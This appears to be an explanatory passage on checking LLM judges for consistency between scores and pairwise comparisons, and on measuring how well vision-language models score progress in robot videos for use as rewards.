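In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) study cycles and conflicts between scores and direct comparisons. Their conflict ratio counts cases like the earlier example, in which an 8 loses to a 7. It also counts pairs that have equal scores but a winner in direct comparison, and pairs that have different scores but tie in direct comparison.

The paper attributes many of these conflicts to coarse scores. It proves that two answers can get the same printed score even when probability-weighted scores, like those of Girrbach and colleagues, would separate them. But averages can lose information too, since putting all the probability on 3 gives the same average as splitting it evenly between 2 and 4.

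TrustJudge has the judge give scores on a 100-point scale, averages them over the full probability distribution, and converts the result back to the original scale. For direct comparisons, it adds up the probabilities from both presentation orders. Suppose the judge gives A, B and a tie probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in one order, and 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in the other. The baseline method records a tie because the two orders produce different winners. TrustJudge's totals are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20, so A wins.

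The next table shows the results before and after. A set of five responses is "contradictory" if at least three of its verdicts contradict one another. Accuracy is the share of comparisons that match labels checked by people.

| Judge | Score conflicts | Contradictory sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
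| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Much of the fall in score conflicts comes simply from using probabilities. G-Eval, an earlier method that also weights scores by probability, reduced the 70B model's score conflicts to 15.8 per cent.

The percentages of contradictory sets look high partly because each set of five responses contains ten triples, and one contradictory triple is enough to count the whole set. Most of the baseline's contradictions also involve ties, many of which it created by recording swap conflicts as ties. TrustJudge removes most of these ties by choosing a winner. This can raise accuracy even without better judgment, because a tie counts as wrong whenever the label names a winner, while a random choice would be right half the time. For the 70B model, contradictory sets fell by 71 per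 cent, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

SAGE found that judges' scores and comparisons disagreed much more often when the answers were similar. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78 per cent of pairs in the easy set but only 42 per cent in the hard set, probably in part because similar answers often received equal scores. Doing well on one of these checks is also weak evidence that a judge will do well on the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had far fewer swap conflicts than GPT-5-Chat, but its scores and comparisons agreed less often, on 69 per cent of easy pairs and 33 per cent of hard ones.

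### Removing contradictions from training data

Developers often train a small judge on a larger judge's verdicts, so the small judge may learn the larger one's contradictions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, filter out these contradictions with a tournament graph. Each response to a prompt is a point, and an arrow runs from the loser of each comparison to the winner. If reversing the order of the two responses changes the winner, arrows run both ways between them.

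The method finds groups of responses in which every member can be reached from every other by following arrows. It ranks the responses in each group by their number of incoming arrows, or wins, and discards every verdict that contradicts the ranking. In a three-way cycle, each response has one win, so all three tie and the method discards all the verdicts between them. It also discards at least one verdict from every swap conflict, so it reduces both cycles and position bias in the training data.

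The filter removed about 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. Yu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on the full data and another on the filtered data, and tested both on responses from seven other models. Filtering reduced the average share of responses in contradictory groups from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent. Removing a random 20 per cent of the data had little effect, so the improvement did not come from having less data.

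These shares are much higher than the other studies' rates because a single verdict can affect a whole group. If a judge compares seven responses correctly except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one error in 21 comparisons puts all seven in a contradictory group. Agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent, which could be chance.

### A consistent judge can be wrong

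A judge that always prefers the longer output and gives longer outputs higher scores passes all three checks, because swapping two outputs doesn't change their length and lengths can't form a cycle. But if a tester adds a false sentence to a correct answer, this judge will prefer the version with the false sentence every time. A judge that ranked every pair in the wrong order would also pass all three checks.

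Something similar may have happened with GPT-3.5-Turbo in the non-transitivity study. It was a much weaker judge than GPT-4-Turbo, and over 96 per cent of prompts had at least one swap conflict. But after averaging over both orders, its strict contradiction rate was only 0.25 to 1.99 per cent, no worse overall than GPT-4-Turbo's. Xu and colleagues suggest that fixed preferences, such as one for longer responses, dominated its judgments once averaging had removed the effect of position.

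The ranking-level measure is therefore at best a lower bound on the number of mistakes, and a judge that scores zero could still have made any number of them. Constructed pairs can reveal a preference for length because the tester knows which version is worse. Consistency checks are more useful for natural outputs, where the tester doesn't know this.

### Cycles that may reflect real trade-offs

Even the lower bound assumes that the outputs have an order. Yu and colleagues give an example in which they may not, with three responses that differ in rigour, vividness and richness. The best rank on each criterion is 3.

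| Response | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the judge prefers whichever response is better on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The judge may have made an error. A developer who wants to select one response or assign rewards needs a ranking, and this judge can't provide one. Each response's ranks add up to 6, so the judge could have called all three equal. Alternatively, each verdict may be a reasonable answer to which response is better on most criteria. In that case, the tester is wrong to assume that three responses with different strengths must have a single order.

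A tester can check whether trade-offs between criteria caused a cycle by asking about one criterion at a time. If they did, the cycle should disappear. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, with separate prompts for factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Under the baseline method, Llama 3.1 70B still gave contradictory answers on an average of 18.3 per cent of triples. This result makes it unlikely that trade-offs explain most contradictions, although helpfulness can itself involve trade-offs and the average doesn't show the rate for factuality alone. The close link between cycles and swap conflicts also suggests error, since a real trade-off doesn't depend on which response comes first.

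A cycle among the Apollo answers A0 to A3 must reflect an error by the judge, because their order on accuracy is fixed and any cycle includes at least one inversion. For open-ended responses, if a cycle persists when the presentation order is swapped but disappears when the judge considers one criterion at a time, it is better treated as a sign that the responses have no single overall ranking than as a fault in the judge.

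## Testing scorers of progress in video and robotics

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward, and writing one by hand for every task is slow. Many developers instead use a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, to estimate from video how far the robot has progressed through the task. Given some frames and the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", the model might return 60 per cent. Developers can then reward each action by how much it raises the estimate, so a rise from 60 to 65 per cent earns 0.05.

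In a video of a successful demonstration, later frames usually show the task closer to completion, so the frames form a graded series that nobody has to build or label.

### Value-order correlation

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual measure, value-order correlation (VOC), which is the rank correlation between the frames' predicted progress and their order in time. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means the predictions rise at every step.

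Suppose a scorer rates five frames of the cup task, in order, at 10, 30, 60, 50 and 90 per cent. The ranks of these predictions are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. With $d_i$ as the difference between a frame's rank and its position,

$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9.$$

The original formula sorts the frames by their predicted values. If the software leaves tied frames in time order, a model that gives every frame the same value gets a perfect score of 1. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving constant predictions a score of zero.

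*OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) measured VOC for 13 models, all now old, on 50 episodes from each of four robot datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92 on the easiest dataset and 0.33 on the hardest. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, scored 0.64 on the easiest and 0.02 on its worst. According to the paper, open models reach about 60 to 70 per cent of the closed models' performance, but the gap varies far more than that between datasets. On the nyu_franka dataset, the best open model scored 0.10 and GPT-4o scored 0.53.

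A low VOC can also mean that the video is bad. Budzianowski and colleagues use the measure to clean datasets, and in one set of 150 episodes the predictions revealed a single faulty one. To judge the scorer, a tester therefore has to check that the demonstrations are sound and the instructions clear. In one dataset, the instruction to dig grass and dump it in a truck did not specify how much, and predicted progress often fell where it should have risen.

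### Scores that rise with the clock

A model that raised its estimate with each frame would get a VOC of 1 whatever the robot did. Ma and colleagues found that real models shown the frames in order tended to return steadily rising values for every video, good or bad. Budzianowski and colleagues saw the same reliance on frame order in the closed models they tested. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that any score that rises with time passes this test.

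Ma and colleagues therefore shuffled the frames, so that a frame's position in the input no longer revealed its time. They left the first frame in place and labelled it as the start. Without a labelled first frame the task can be ambiguous, since a video of a door opening looks much like a reversed video of one closing. All the *OpenGVL* results above come from shuffled frames.

Shuffling the frames has two limits. A model could still do fairly well by rating each frame on how different it looks from the first, without using the instruction. Also, a scorer that rewards a robot during a task receives the frames in order, so a good result on shuffled frames does not show that it will ignore elapsed time during the task.

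Reversing the video tests the scorer on ordered frames. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2025) presents VLAC, which takes two frames and predicts how much nearer the second is to the goal. Adding up these changes gives a progress curve, which should fall when the video runs backwards. The reversed-order correlation (VROC) is 1 if the curve falls at every step. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter version without a reference demonstration.

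| Dataset | VOC | VROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge (in the training data) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| RT1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| RH20T | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| EgoDex (human hands) | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| EgoDex, model trained without the Ego4D videos | 0.58 | −0.41 |

The last row is the clearest case of a misleading VOC. This model's estimate tended to rise whether the video ran forwards or backwards, even though its score of 0.58 looks moderately good. When its training data included the Ego4D videos of human activity, VLAC had the opposite problem and did better on reversed video than on forward video.

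Zhai and colleagues combine the two correlations by taking the harmonic mean, which fails when one correlation is negative. For the last row it gives −2.8, although neither correlation can go below −1. Reporting both correlations is safer.

VLAC's high scores on Bridge are also weaker evidence than they look, because its training labels and VOC both assume that progress rises with time. In a more independent check with one reference demonstration, the harmonic mean was 0.89 on videos of successful attempts and 0.44 on failed ones, so the model was not merely counting frames. But failed videos have no known order of progress, and an attempt that fails at the last moment should score nearly as well as a success.

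### Forward, back and round again

*RoboValue* combines reversal with a test of memory, on 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. Its Cycle-VOC measure plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. The scorer's estimate should rise until the video reverses and then fall. Cycle-VOC correlates the estimates with this expected order in each half and averages the two results. A scorer whose estimate always rises with time gets 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, so its average is zero.

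Memory-VOC uses tasks in which the scene keeps returning to a similar state. For example, a robot putting several pens in a holder brings its arm back to the same place after each one. A scorer that judges only the current frame will give those moments similar values, even though the robot has completed more of the task each time. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a scorer can do well on Memory-VOC just by raising its score as time passes, so the two measures have to be read together.

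The first row of the table follows from the definitions. The others are results for models that received no demonstration of the task.

| Scorer | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the clock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TOPReward 32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| RoboMeter 4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| RynnValue 4B | 0.73 | 0.82 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
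| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

TOPReward scores progress by the probability a model gives to the statement that the task is complete. It behaves much like the clock, and written timestamps can't explain this because Liu and colleagues removed them from its input. TOPReward's 8-billion-parameter version had a lower VOC (0.82) but a higher Cycle-VOC (0.39), so a developer choosing by VOC alone would have picked the version that handles reversals worse.

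RoboMeter and RynnValue have the opposite weakness. They respond well when progress reverses but fail to account for finished work when the scene repeats, even though they receive earlier frames. Only Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol did well on all three measures. GPT-6.1 Sol was prompted to keep credit for completed steps and remove it for steps that were later undone, which may explain some of its success.

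Reversal has exceptions too, because some tasks stay done when the video runs backward. If the task is to press a doorbell, the reversed half shows the hand moving away from a bell it has already pressed. A scorer that takes the earlier press into account could reasonably keep its progress estimate high, but it would get a lower Cycle-VOC score for doing so. The measure suits tasks whose result stays visible, such as putting a cup on a shelf.

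None of these three measures shows whether the scorer uses the instruction. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the video fixed and changing the object, action, placement or a constraint in the instruction. A scorer passes if the true instruction yields a larger rise in progress than each of the four altered ones, so guessing would pass a fifth of the time. Flora passed on 70 per cent of videos and GPT-6.1 Sol on 47 per cent. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B, which received one demonstration of each task, had a VOC of 0.93 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.94 but passed on 1 per cent. It usually gave the same rise for true and altered instructions, which suggests that it was comparing the video with the demonstration and making little use of the instruction.

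### Setbacks and retries

Real attempts include dropped objects, pauses and second tries, so progress does not always rise with time, even when the attempt succeeds. In the five-frame example, the estimate fell from 60 to 50 per cent at the fourth frame, which would be correct if the cup slipped at that moment. The accurate scorer would still get 0.9, while one whose estimate rose at every frame would get 1.

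Current models handle setbacks badly. In another *RoboValue* test, a robot makes a mistake, tries to correct it and fails. The progress estimate should fall with the mistake, rise during the attempted correction and fall again once the correction has clearly failed. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest VOC of any model tested, but its estimate showed the final fall in only 48 per cent of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose among them, but the moment-to-moment scores tracked how far the attempt had run more closely than the state of the task. A developer may therefore have good reason to use such a model to pick out successful runs but not to reward each step.

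The error does most harm when the estimate is used to reward each step. If the estimate rises from 60 to 62 per cent while a cup is falling, training rewards the robot for dropping it. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the order that the scorer learns from. The state just after a drop is clearly worse than the state just before it, even though nobody can say exactly how much progress remains. Annotators therefore mark stalls, setbacks and recoveries, and each mark gives an ordering constraint between moments of the same video. They apply the marks strictly, so a missed grasp, for example, counts as a setback only if the robot already had hold of the object.

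For a setback followed by a recovery, the training loss on a frame in between is

$$\ell = \big[\,p - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\,\big]_+^2,$$

where $p$ is the predicted progress for that frame, $p_a$ and $p_r$ are the predictions before the setback and after the recovery, $m$ is a margin, and $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 before the drop and 0.65 after the robot picks the cup up again, and the margin is 0.10. A prediction of 0.70 for the dropped cup costs $0.20^2 = 0.04$, and any prediction of 0.50 or less costs nothing.

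Successful videos without such events still get their labels from elapsed time, because the constraints alone do not set a scale. In an ablation, one model continued training on only the constraints. It satisfied 59 per cent of the marked relations on held-out videos, more than any other version, but its predictions within a video varied by only 0.002 on average, and differences that small give almost no reward.

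Training on both signals gave the best results. On four simulated tasks, the robot's success rate averaged over the learning period was 36.7 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent with time labels alone and 19.4 per cent with time labels plus preferences between whole videos. When Nie and colleagues kept the extra videos but removed the loss on the constraints, the rate was 19.1 per cent, so the gain came from the constraints. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, the success rate on three insertion tasks was 60.0 per cent with Event2Reward and 37.8 per cent with RoboMeter.

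The scorer is still far from monotone. In the ablation, the version trained on both signals satisfied only 54 per cent of the marked relations, up from 42 per cent with time labels alone. The 54 per cent figure comes from 46 videos in which the robot never recovered. This modest improvement in ordering was apparently enough to help training a great deal.

### Moving scores to fit a known order

When scores break an order that the developer trusts, the developer can also correct the scores. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this to the training data of a robot reward model. To label the data, GPT-5-mini rated videos from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, and did the same for answers to questions about the videos. In 20.15 per cent of pairs, the ratings reversed the direct comparison.

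Their method keeps the comparisons and changes the ratings to the nearest values consistent with them, using the same isotonic fit that can measure the size of a violation. In the paper's example, the comparisons rank four items from worst to best, and the items' ratings in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two ratings are out of order, so both become 2.5. Rounding to whole numbers gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.

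A theorem states when this helps. Let $g$ be the true scores, $s$ the raw ratings and $\hat s$ the fitted values before rounding. If the order agrees with the true scores, then

$$\lVert \hat s - g\rVert^2 \le \lVert s - g\rVert^2 - \lVert \hat s - s\rVert^2.$$

The fitted values are never further from the true scores than the raw ratings are, and they are strictly closer whenever the raw ratings broke the order. This is because the sets of scores that respect the order form a convex region that contains the true scores, and moving $s$ from outside such a region to the nearest point in it brings $s$ closer to every point in the region. If the true scores in the example are 1, 2, 3 and 5, fitting reduces the squared error from 2 to 0.5.

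The guarantee no longer holds once the fitted scores are rounded. Suppose the true scores of two videos are 1 and 2, and the raw ratings are 3 and 2. The fit changes both ratings to 2.5 and lowers the squared error from 4 to 2.5, but rounding then changes both to 3 and raises the error to 5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can add error but report that the effect is small in their data.

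The assumption that the order is right matters more, because a wrong comparison makes the method spoil correct ratings. The paper relies on comparisons because they agreed with people better than ratings did. However, GPT-5-mini matched the human label on only 82 per cent of test comparisons, where the options were win, lose and tie. Some of the mismatches involve ties, but the order must still be wrong for a fair number of training pairs, and the theorem does not cover those pairs.

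After correction, no ratings in the training data reverse the order given by a comparison. The method guarantees this, and the standard is weak because tied ratings also meet it. Better evidence comes from 7,030 test items that people labelled. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.09 overall when trained on the raw labels and 77.96 when trained with the corrected ones. Agreement between the model's own ratings and comparisons rose more, from 64.81 to 71.90 per cent.

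Even these gains may not come entirely from the correction. The second model also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which used the corrected ratings. Without that stage, its agreement was 67.08 per cent and its overall score was 76.59, lower than that of the first model, which was trained on raw labels. A fairer comparison would give the first model the same extra stage, using the uncorrected ratings.
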